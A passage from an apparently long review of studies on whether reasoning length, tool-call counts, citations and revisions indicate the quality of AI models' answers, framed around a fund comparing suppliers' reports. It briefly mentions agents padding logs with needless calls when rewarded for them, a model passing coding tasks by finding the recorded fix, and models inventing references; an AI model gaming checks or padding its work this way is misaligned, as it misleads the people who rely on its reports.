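On the maths problems, choosing the longest attempt instead of a random one lowered accuracy by 12 to 19 percentage points, and choosing the shortest raised it by 2 to 16. On the science questions, choosing the longest still lowered accuracy by 5 to 13 points, but choosing the shortest raised it by at most 4 and slightly lowered it for the largest model. The evidence for avoiding the longest attempt is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing the shortest.

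These figures exclude attempts that reached the 32,768-token limit before the reasoning ended, often because the model was stuck in a loop. Counting them as wrong would make long attempts look even worse.

Whether an attempt counts as long depends on the question. Hassid and colleagues split the maths problems into thirds by how often each model solved them. R1-32B's correct answers averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third and 14,400 on the hardest. Its wrong answers were longer than its correct ones in every third, but the gap narrowed from 8,800 tokens on the easiest third to 1,400 on the hardest. On the hardest third of the science questions the gap disappeared, and for three of the four models correct answers were slightly longer than wrong ones.

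*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also finds that length matters most on questions a model sometimes gets right. Accuracy was high at almost every length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest. On questions in between, accuracy peaked when the reasoning was about as long as the average correct answer to the same question, or slightly shorter. Part of that peak comes from the method, which measures each attempt's length against the mean and spread of the correct attempts. If a question has only two correct attempts, both must be close to their average length, while the wrong ones can be any length.

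Hassid and colleagues also used their finding to design a method for answering questions. They started several attempts at once, stopped them all when the first three had finished reasoning, and took the most common answer among those three. This beat a majority vote among all the attempts for nearly every model and number of attempts, and was up to 33% faster. Using only the first attempt to finish worked well when there were few attempts, but for three of the four models it fell behind the majority vote as the number of attempts grew.

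#### Why the long attempts go wrong

Wang and colleagues, who had traced long responses to early mistakes, also tested how well a model recovers from such mistakes. They cut off wrong answers after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the text and had the model continue from there. They then counted how often the model's accuracy was more than 25% or more than 75% lower, in relative terms, than when it started the problem afresh.

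For most of the wrong answers, accuracy dropped markedly even when the model kept only the first 20% of the text, and it dropped further when the model kept more. So the reasoning usually went wrong early, and the model seldom recovered, however much more it wrote. Both models were small, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may recover more often.

Wrong answers also contained more signs of revision. Hassid and colleagues counted words that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively". R1-32B used them 95 times on average in correct maths attempts and 352 times in wrong ones. Longer texts naturally contain more of these words, but even among attempts of similar length, the correct ones had fewer in almost every comparison, so a reader who takes frequent second thoughts as a sign of care would be misled here.

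### Why some correlations look so strong

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, report an average correlation of −0.594 between token count and accuracy across 32 pairings of eight model variants with four sets of questions. They sorted the answers into five equal groups by length, calculated each group's accuracy, and correlated the five averages. The correlation therefore describes groups, not individual answers. If it held for individual answers, and length and quality were jointly normal, the shorter of two answers would be the better one about 70% of the time.

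Averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual answers, which makes the correlation much stronger. Suppose accuracy across the five groups falls from 60% to 57.5%, 55%, 52.5% and 50%. The five averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with length is −1. Across individual answers, the correlation between length group and correctness is only −0.07. A correlation of −0.594 across group averages is therefore compatible with a very weak relation between length and correctness in individual answers.

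Correlations based on five points are also unstable. If length and accuracy were unrelated, five noisy averages from a single run would still give a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 39% of the time. Since 29 of the 32 correlations were negative, chance probably doesn't explain their direction, but the size of any single correlation means little.

Chen and colleagues also do not say whether they sorted the answers into groups separately for each question. They drew 25 answers per question and cite an earlier study that ranked answers within each question, but they describe their own method only as sorting the "sampled sequences" into groups. If they sorted all the answers together, part of the correlation would reflect differences in difficulty between questions.

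Another result in the same paper is more useful for ranking because it compares answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues drew 48 answers per question and took one majority vote among the shortest half and another among the longest half. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at medium effort, the short half scored 88.0% and the long half 86.7% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. The grouped correlation for the same model and competition was −0.680. Single attempts would probably differ by more than 1.3 points, because voting evens out individual mistakes, but the correlation suggests a far larger difference than the votes show.

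The three positive correlations, of 0.504, 0.682 and 0.871, all came from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. When a model reasons very briefly, the longer attempts may be the ones that include a necessary step. Low effort alone doesn't reverse the relation, though, since the smaller GPT-OSS-20B had negative correlations at low effort on all four sets. (The paper's own alternative to length is the deep-thinking ratio, which is based on the model's internal computations.)

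Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure, −0.576, for logic puzzles. They broke reasoning traces into separate claims, such as which number belongs in a cell, and checked each against the puzzle's solution. The negative figure means that traces with more tokens tended to have a smaller share of true claims. It covers only puzzles that the models solved, so it can't show whether longer reasoning goes with wrong final answers. It also pools different puzzles, and Berdoz and colleagues attribute it mainly to difficulty.

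Difficulty had a strong effect in their benchmark results. GPT-5's average output rose from about 4,200 tokens at the easiest level to 19,900 at the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 84% to 6%. A higher token count did not indicate a better model either. At every level, Kimi K2 used more tokens than GPT-5 and was less accurate.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) also pools different problems, sorting each model's answers to 500 maths problems into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% in the third and fourth tenths and was 44% in the longest tenth, while the accuracy of QwQ and Qwen3 hardly changed with length. The paper takes DeepSeek-R1's long traces as a sign that the model was struggling, but those problems may equally have been harder.

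### Experiments that set the amount of reasoning

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of reasoning, then made it reason for longer. When it was about to stop, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait", so it continued. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three.

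This raised the number of correct answers on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 15 to 17, or from 50% to 57%. The gain levelled off after six additions, and blocking the end of the reasoning too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) continued well past that point with three smaller models. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy followed this pattern for all three models on all three sets of maths problems.

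They suggest that the early gain is an illusion caused by more varied answers. In their mathematical model, the reward for an answer follows a bell curve with centre *μ*<sub>r</sub> and standard deviation *σ*<sub>r</sub>. The model's answers follow another bell curve with centre *μ*<sub>π</sub> and standard deviation *σ*<sub>π</sub>. The expected reward is

exp(−(*μ*<sub>r</sub> − *μ*<sub>π</sub>)² / 2*S*²) / √(2π*S*²), where *S*² = *σ*<sub>r</sub>² + *σ*<sub>π</sub>²

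The expected reward is highest when *S*² equals the squared distance between the two centres. If the centres are 3 apart and *σ*<sub>r</sub> is 1, the expected reward rises from 0.030 to 0.081 as *σ*<sub>π</sub> grows from 1 to 2.8, then falls to 0.058 as *σ*<sub>π</sub> reaches 6. Spreading the answers out puts more of them near the target at first, but spreading them further scatters too many beyond it. Ghosal and colleagues found that adding "Wait" made one model's answers more varied.

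The rise in variety fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it. Their formula keeps the centre of the model's answers fixed, so it assumes that the reasoning doesn't improve, yet the recount of "raspberry" looks like a real correction. A user also benefits from a rise in accuracy whatever causes it. The fall in accuracy is easier to accept as a warning, although the researchers used small models and made them reason far past the point where they would have stopped. A model trained to use a high effort setting may handle long reasoning better.

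#### Tasks where longer reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models worse. One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. The models' reasoning tended to start with the irrelevant details, turn to the simple answer, and then go back to the details.

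Gema and colleagues used both designs on the same tasks. They requested different amounts of reasoning, and separately drew five answers per question without requesting an amount and ranked those answers by length. On questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest of these answers to 30% for the longest, but there was no such fall when they requested more reasoning. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini became more accurate as the requested amount rose. But when no amount was requested, the longer answers to a given puzzle were more often wrong.

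These tasks were designed to expose failures, and there was no decline on standard arithmetic problems, so the results don't show how often reasoning does harm in ordinary use. But the distractors resemble a common problem in research. A system that opens ninety web pages about Japan will read a lot that is irrelevant to the size of the elderly market.

### Effort settings in models from 2026

More recent experiments mostly use the effort settings that developers offer, which models learn to use during training. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the kind of data work that large companies do. The table shows the average scores of four models at each setting.

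| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |

All the Claude and GPT-6 models with effort settings improved with each increase in effort, and going from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did best at medium. Qwen's decline at higher settings may be partly because it can hold less text at once than the other models. It ran out of room in 65 runs, which happens sooner when it reasons at length.

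Longer reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests agents' judgement in scientific experiments, partly with an interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that contain the true value. On 38 of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.9 times better at high effort than at its default, and 28 times better at extra-high. Its typical output grew from 5,100 tokens to 47,000 as effort increased. Other models gained little, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still did poorly. GPT-6 Astra did well at its default setting with few tokens, so ranking different suppliers' models by token count would have undervalued it.

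Models that are already nearly always right have little to gain from more reasoning. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised GPT-5 Nano's accuracy from 77.0% to 84.3% and GPT-5.5's from 95.0% to 95.6%, while Grok 4.3's fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. In *GTAGym* (2026), which uses tasks set in a video game, three models did not consistently do better at maximum effort than at high effort, though the runs came from separate batches rather than a controlled comparison.

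#### Single tasks can go the other way

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' results on individual maths, science, programming and command-line tasks at different effort settings. The models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

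Most of these losses may be due to luck. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per setting, and a model can fail a task on one run and pass it on the next at the same setting. When they made four runs on another set of programming tasks, the reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so they don't claim that higher effort makes a model worse at particular tasks. But the fund will probably buy only one report from each system, and a higher setting doesn't guarantee that this report will be better.

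Higher effort can also raise scores by making a model more likely to find an existing answer. In one set of programming tasks, the project's history contained the correct fix, and GPT-5.6-sol looked at it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. This kind of gain won't carry over to uncheckable work such as estimating the size of Japan's elderly market in 2050, because there is no recorded answer to find.

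Economists call something a credence good when its buyers can't tell how much of it they needed, even after receiving it. Sun and colleagues apply the term to reasoning effort, because a correct answer doesn't show whether a cheaper setting would have produced it too. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues recommend starting with the lowest setting and raising it only after a check finds a failure, which usually saves money with no loss of accuracy. The fund can't follow this advice, because it has no way to check whether the cheap report is wrong.

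### How both results can be true

A higher token limit can help a model even if its longest attempts are still its worst. In an invented example, a model finds a good approach to a problem in 60% of its attempts and finishes those in 4,000 tokens. In the other 40%, it starts badly and needs 12,000 tokens, so it has to guess if the limit cuts it off sooner.

| | Share of attempts | Correct with a 6,000-token limit | Correct with a 15,000-token limit |
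|---|---|---|---|
| Good start, 4,000 tokens | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Bad start, 12,000 tokens | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| All attempts | 100% | 58% | 66% |

Raising the limit improves average accuracy from 58% to 66%, because the model can recover from some of the bad starts. With the higher limit, the short attempts are still right 90% of the time and the long ones only 30%. If the model makes eight attempts, the longest almost certainly started badly, so it is right about 31% of the time, compared with 66% for a random attempt.

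Muennighoff and colleagues observed both patterns in one model. Adding "Wait" made it more accurate. When they instead generated complete answers repeatedly until one fell below a length limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. On one problem that the model solved with a limit of 4,000 tokens but not with 8,000, the shorter attempt went straight to the right approach, while the longer one repeatedly backtracked. Generating answers until a short one appears selects attempts that went well, whereas adding "Wait" changes the attempt itself.

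The same explanation accounts for much of why accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Very short reasoning may leave out a step that the problem needs, so some extra length helps. Beyond that, longer attempts are increasingly ones that began badly. Forcing a model to reason for longer may also send it into loops, distract it with irrelevant details or use up the space it has for text. The best length depends on the problem and the model, so no single number of tokens marks where reasoning becomes excessive.

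The fund would find token counts hard to interpret for this reason. If one supplier's system used 60,000 reasoning tokens and another's used 20,000, the first may have run at a higher setting, which is a mildly good sign, or it may have struggled with the task, which is a bad sign. Knowing the settings would help, but comparing several runs of one system at the same setting would help more, because an unusually long run could then be a warning.

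### From maths problems to open-ended work

In Hassid and colleagues' results, the shortest attempt had a smaller advantage on science questions than on maths questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a skill further from maths, theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. One of its tests, HiToM, uses stories with deceptive characters and asks questions such as where one person thinks another thinks an object is. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on HiToM at the lowest effort setting and 0.693 at the highest. On ToMATO, a test based on conversations, effort made almost no difference.

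Wrong answers on HiToM also tended to be long. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes clustered at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Limiting reasoning to 1,500 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.481 to 0.706. With reasoning switched off, it scored 0.558. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex social questions.

A technical limit may explain much of this. Gong and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens wherever they could. At four or five characters per token, that is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the length at which DeepSeek-R1's mistakes clustered. Many of those answers may have hit the cap before reaching a conclusion. Ending the reasoning at 1,500 tokens would then help by leaving room for an answer, and if the cap applied to o3, it would have lowered accuracy most at the higher effort settings.

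All three of their tests are also multiple-choice. When Gong and colleagues removed the options from HiToM, the reasoning models did much better, because they had been matching options to the story instead of working out the answer. If changing the format matters that much on the same stories, these results are a poor basis for predicting how reasoning length relates to the quality of a forty-page report.

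On tests of factual knowledge, reasoning can increase both correct answers and made-up ones, or hallucinations. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with reasoning switched on and off. On short factual questions, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 12.6% to 22.4%, but also raised its hallucination rate from 29.1% to 48.1%. It seems to have attempted many questions that it would otherwise have declined. GPT-5 gained accuracy on the same questions and hallucinated less. In a market report, Gemini's pattern would mean more correct figures but also many more invented ones, and a reader couldn't tell them apart.

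A model working on a maths problem usually stops soon after it reaches an answer that passes its own checks, so a long trace often means that its first approaches failed. Open-ended work, such as a report on Japan's elderly market, has no such stopping point. A system may reason for longer about the report because it can't reconcile two sources, or because it is comparing three population projections that a quicker attempt would have ignored. The fund can't distinguish these cases by token count, and the maths results don't show which is more common.

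## Tool calls, sources and revisions in AI agents' work

An agent's log is more informative than a count of reasoning tokens, because it records what the agent searched for, which pages it opened and what came back. The pension fund could ask each of its eight suppliers for a log. The studies below judged agents only by their results, so the agents gained nothing by padding their logs. A model trained with a reward for tool calls might pad its log with unnecessary calls.

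### Do agents do better when they search more?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports the most favourable figure. The number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. On the company's own research tests, a lead agent directing several others did 90.2% better than a single agent. Anthropic concluded that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens.

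The 80% probably comes from comparing average scores rather than repeated attempts at one question. If each data point were a single right or wrong answer, token use would have to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Averaging can make a weak relation look very strong, as it did in Chen and colleagues' five groups of answers. The analysis also pools different models, since the choice of model is one of its factors. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

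Experiments that limit the number of tool calls show more clearly what the calls contribute. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a search agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp under different call limits. Each limit applied separately to searches and to opening pages.

| Limit for each tool | Searches per question | Pages opened | Correct |
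|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% |
| 10, with remaining calls displayed | 8.5 | 1.1 | 12.8% |

Raising the limit on calls tenfold added only 2.3 percentage points, because the agent usually stopped long before it ran out. That gain may be partly luck, since most of it came between limits of 30 and 100, where the agent made only half a search more per question. Showing the agent how many calls remained helped as much as the higher limit, with 40% fewer searches.

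A limit on tool calls matters when it cuts the work short. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tests an agent that answers questions from databases of linked facts. With ten calls, the agent ran out before answering 118 of the 258 questions in the larger set. With thirty, it ran out on only 11, and accuracy was much higher. Raising the limit further brought no measurable gain, and the agent still averaged only about 13 turns.

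Too much searching can also reduce accuracy. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini peaked when it could make about 7 searches, then declined as the limit rose to 19. The share of unanswerable questions it recognised also fell, from 52.3% to 46.3%. This is worrying for the fund, because no search can find the actual size of Japan's elderly market in 2050, and a system that keeps searching may become more likely to present some number as the answer.

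Because all these experiments set the limit from outside, they don't show whether the report with the most searches is the best of eight.

### Successful and failed runs

When agents decide for themselves how much to do, their failed runs are usually longer than their successful ones. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 97,000 runs of a research agent on about 6,000 questions. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) and *TensorBench* (2026) count the calls that coding agents made.

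| Runs | Average calls, successful | Average calls, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions, Li and colleagues | 38.4 | 71.7 |
| Coding, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* | 7.2 | 12.95 |
| Coding with Gemini 3.1, *TensorBench* | 66 | 115 |
| Coding with Claude 4.7, *TensorBench* | 69 | 69 |

These averages pool different tasks, so much of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. In Li and colleagues' data, more than a fifth of the questions were almost never solved and about three tenths were almost always solved, so failed runs come mostly from hard questions. The researchers had 16 attempts at each question, enough to properly compare runs on the same question, but their averages don't do this.

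Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of 500 software problems four times, then ranked the four attempts by the number of tokens used. The attempt with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one with the fewest. Accuracy rose slightly from the attempt with the fewest tokens to the one with the second fewest, then levelled off. Someone choosing among these attempts would have had a small reason to avoid the one with the fewest tokens and no reason to prefer the one with the most.

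This relation is much weaker than the one Hassid and colleagues found in maths, where the longest attempt was clearly the worst. One reason may be that some of the extra steps in coding are useful tests. But the costly attempts also contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, so at least some of the extra work was repetition without progress.

Token totals also exaggerate differences in the number of steps, because most agents reread the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 20 steps reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens. One that takes 40 steps reads 820,000, almost four times as many. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, failed tasks took 1.8 times as many calls as solved ones but 2.7 times as many tokens.

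#### Why call counts from different suppliers don't compare

Counting calls instead of tokens has its own problems. Some agents bundle several searches into one call. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examines 1,243 failed research runs that averaged 36.7 calls, or 57.3 operations when bundled operations are counted separately. Other agents delegate calls to a sub-agent. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), a sub-agent made 68.8% of one system's calls, and the main agent never saw them directly. The count also depends on the software around the model. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), the SWE-agent framework usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands.

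Some models also call tools whether or not they need them. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks that models can mostly solve unaided, such as small sums and well-known facts. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it needed a tool, and used the prediction to steer the model. Across six models, this removed 38% of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

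If one of the fund's suppliers reports ninety searches and another reports six, the difference may come from how their agents bundle or delegate searches, or from habit. A very low count is easier to interpret. The shortest runs in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* did badly because many had stalled before doing any real work. A report based on a single failed search is worth sending back.

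### What the calls achieved

The share of tool calls that fail could be a better guide to an answer's quality than the number that fail. In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, that could run Python code while solving competition maths problems. Its wrong answers followed an average of 14.6 failed calls and its right answers 2.0, but a few runs that got badly stuck account for much of that gap, since the medians were only 4 and 1. The average share of calls that failed was 60.2% for wrong answers and 41.8% for right ones.

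These figures again pool easy and hard problems, but Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on the same problems. Once the model had fixed an error, their method deleted the failed attempts from the text the model was working with. If the model hadn't fixed the error within two further turns, the method made it restart that step, and after repeated failures prompted it to reason without the tool. On problems from the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, while the average number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2. Difficulty can't explain that improvement, so failed calls seem to do some damage themselves, although the method changes several things at once.

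Not every error is a bad sign. *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah, 2025) tested models on questions about World Bank data and found that error messages did not often make them less accurate. A mistyped country code, for example, is easy to correct. In Zhang and colleagues' runs too, when the model fixed an error, it usually did so within a few turns, and it rarely recovered after that. A long unbroken series of failures is therefore probably a stronger warning than the total number of failures.

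*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) sorts failed runs by what agents did after a tool returned an error. In 48.6% of these runs, the agent kept calling tools without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. The first figure partly reflects the choice of the median number of later calls as the cut-off for heavy use. Still, agents failed both after making many more calls and after making few.

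#### Two runs with ten calls each

In this invented log, one system attempts the fund's question twice and makes ten calls each time.

| Call | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for population projections; finds an official one | Searches for the size of the market; finds a consultancy's page |
| 2 | Opens the projection | Opens the page; access denied |
| 3 | Searches for spending by age; finds a household survey | Opens the page again; access denied |
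| 4 | Opens the survey | Rewords the search; finds the same page |
| 5 | Multiplies people by spending | Opens a saved copy; error |
| 6 | Searches for a second projection; finds one | Rewords the search; finds a blog |
| 7 | Opens the second projection | Opens the blog; finds a figure for 2030 and a link |
| 8 | Recalculates; the estimate falls | Follows the link; page missing |
| 9 | Opens the survey's notes; care homes are left out | Opens the consultancy's page again; access denied |
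| 10 | Recalculates with care homes included | Extends the blog's figure to 2050 |

Both runs made the same number of calls, but none of the first run's calls failed and half of the second's did. The failure rate would not distinguish the first run from a third that opened ten poor blogs without an error. To tell those two apart, someone at the fund has to read what the calls returned, or at least see that calls 6 to 10 of the first run tested its estimate.

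Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a similar pair of real runs, in which two coding agents each took 32 steps on one task. The agent that failed started editing at once and never got out of a cycle of edits and errors. The successful one read the code first, but it also made a series of failed edits before a test passed. Someone counting errors partway through could easily have judged that both runs were failing.

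In one study of 19 agents, the agents that waited longer before the first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent a larger share of their steps on checks (0.50), although one agent solved 78% of tasks with almost no checks. Each agent behaved much the same way on simple and complex tasks, so these habits can help identify the better agents but not an agent's better runs. *TensorBench* also found roughly no relation between running the tests and success when comparing runs by the same agent.

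The choice of tools distinguishes an agent's successful runs from its failed ones, though weakly. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times each. In 515 cases, a model both succeeded and failed at the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in a majority of the successful runs by other families of models, then measured each run's overlap with that list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. If a run uses all four tools on a list and one other, its overlap is 4/5, or 0.8.

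Overlap was 0.06 higher on average in successful runs, and 0.05 higher after adjusting for length. The successful runs had the higher overlap in about 60% of cases, roughly what a correlation of 0.3 would give. Agents retried a failed tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs, so retrying did not indicate whether a run would succeed.

Lee argues that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure. But the difference was not statistically clear until three quarters of the way through a run, and an agent already in trouble may start trying unusual tools. The measure also requires a set of runs known to have succeeded. The fund has no such set for a market estimate, so it couldn't compute the overlap.

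### Citations and the claims they support

*DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two measures of citation quality. Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that are correct, meaning that the source supports the statement it is cited for. Citation thoroughness is the number of correct citations divided by the number the answer could have made from its sources. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and could have had ten correct ones. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Adding three citations, only one of them correct, would lower accuracy to 50% and raise thoroughness to 50%. Whether the longer list is better depends on which measure the reader cares about.

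*OpenBioRQ* (2026) is unusually relevant to the fund because its questions are unsolved biomedical ones. It counts the real papers cited by each of three models and uses AI judges to assess whether each paper supported the claim.

| Model | Real papers cited | Support | Partly support | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
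| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

The models that cited more also had a larger share of citations that supported the claim. But there are only three models, and they differ in much more than how often they cite. The figures for GLM-5.1 are based on 97 citations, and unlike the other two, it invented many of its references, mostly clinical trial identifiers. Even the best model's citations fully supported the claim less than half the time. Citing the wrong paper had no detectable link to whether the answer was otherwise well grounded.

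A system can cite sources more often and still support fewer of its claims. *DeepSurvey* (2026) introduces a system that writes literature surveys and compares it with earlier systems. One of these, SurveyForge, had 0.307 citations per sentence to DeepSurvey's 0.287, but only 50% of its claims were supported, compared with 63% of DeepSurvey's. DeepSurvey had more citations in total, so a reader would have picked the better-supported surveys by counting citations, but not by comparing citations per sentence.

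*MagTrace* (2026) compares ways of using published papers to find out how materials are magnetically ordered. With a single search, the system produced 1,274 citations that a judge could check against an abstract, and it scored 0.81 for citations that were real, eligible and supportive. A full agent produced only 550 checkable citations and scored 0.87, but the abstract contradicted the claim slightly more often (7% against 5%). Both differences are small compared with the effect of searching at all, since the score without any search was 0.43.

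A report can have a long bibliography even when the search behind it found little. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examines reports from Asta, an AI research assistant. Longer searches generally led to more citations in the text, but the number of references was unrelated to how many relevant publications the search retrieved. For half the queries, the report cited more references than the number of relevant papers the search had found.

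A short bibliography can result from care. As *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out, many systems deliberately discard duplicates and weak sources. It also warns that checking citations one at a time marks a claim as unsupported if it combines several sources and none of them establishes it alone. The best part of a market report could fail such a check if it is an estimate that multiplies a population projection from one source by a spending figure from another, because the estimate appears in neither.

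Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that finding the right source matters more than finding many. They tested an agent on a fixed collection of documents and knew which ones contained the evidence for each answer. The agent was right 86.7% of the time when it opened one of these documents, 61.8% when one merely appeared in its search results, and 7.9% when it opened none. They also tested the agent with fewer tools. With only a search tool, it made 70.6 calls per question and got 43.9% right. When it could also open documents and find text within them, it made 50.0 calls per question and got 62.2% right.

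The fund doesn't know which documents contain the evidence, and the documents it gets may not be worth reading. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of its early research agents, which searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Human testers noticed that the agents chose content farms, which publish pages designed to rank highly in search engines, over academic papers, so Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions.

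These citation studies compare systems, set-ups or questions. None compares several reports by one system on the same question, so it is still untested whether the better-referenced of two such reports is usually the better supported.

### Revisions with and without new information

Revising an answer can correct a mistake or introduce one. If a share *a* of first answers are right, and revision corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

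(1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

The same habit of revision can help a weak system but not a strong one. Suppose revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If half the first answers are right, accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points. If 80% are right, the gains and losses cancel.

Revision can leave a research report less well supported. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) counts the claims and citations in deep research agents' reports before and after the agents revise them. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations. After a round of self-reflection, 68% of the reports from another agent, Sonar, had no citations left. A third agent, LC ODR, made notably more claims after self-reflection, but without a matching increase in supported claims.

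Requests to revise the content or format also left reports less well supported. After these requests, LC ODR made about as many claims as before, or slightly more, but fewer of them had citations or support. One agent, DR Tulu, stayed fairly consistent throughout. These counts measure support for claims, not whether the conclusions are right, so a revised report could in principle have a better estimate and worse references. But a reader who can't check the estimate would have less evidence for judging it.

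Revision works much better when it brings in new information. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models the first terms of a hidden logical formula and a set of examples, and asked for the next term. A random guess would be right 1 time in 220. When the formula was very long, Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of 100 problems without tools and 49 of 50 when it could write and run code.

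Koplow and colleagues took the code tool away from two smaller models after a successful step, to find out whether the benefit came from running the code or from the chance to revise. The models could still see the working program and its output, and they had three chances to revise their answer to the next step. Accuracy went from 0.2% to zero for the smaller of the two and stayed at 0.4% for the larger, no better than guessing. On a harder version of the task with the tool available, the larger model often needed to run its code only once, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and revising to solve the problem reliably.

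This is an extreme case, because the models could barely do the task without code. They had almost no right answers that revision could make wrong, and rereading could hardly reveal their mistakes. On an easier problem, checking again can be enough to correct a mistake, as when Muennighoff and colleagues' model recounted the letters in "raspberry".

Search agents can also gain from rechecking an answer if they use the check to find new information. Liu and colleagues told their agent that when it proposed an answer, it should use its remaining tool calls to consult different sources before concluding. Accuracy improved at first, then levelled off.

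A count of revisions doesn't distinguish these cases. In Bai and colleagues' coding runs, the attempts with the most repeated edits were no more accurate than those with fewer. If the fund obtained the drafts and logs behind a report on Japan, it would learn more from what came just before each change than from the number of changes. An estimate lowered after the agent newly opened a population projection has a reason the fund can examine, unlike one lowered after only an instruction to reflect.

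## Training experiments that reward visible effort

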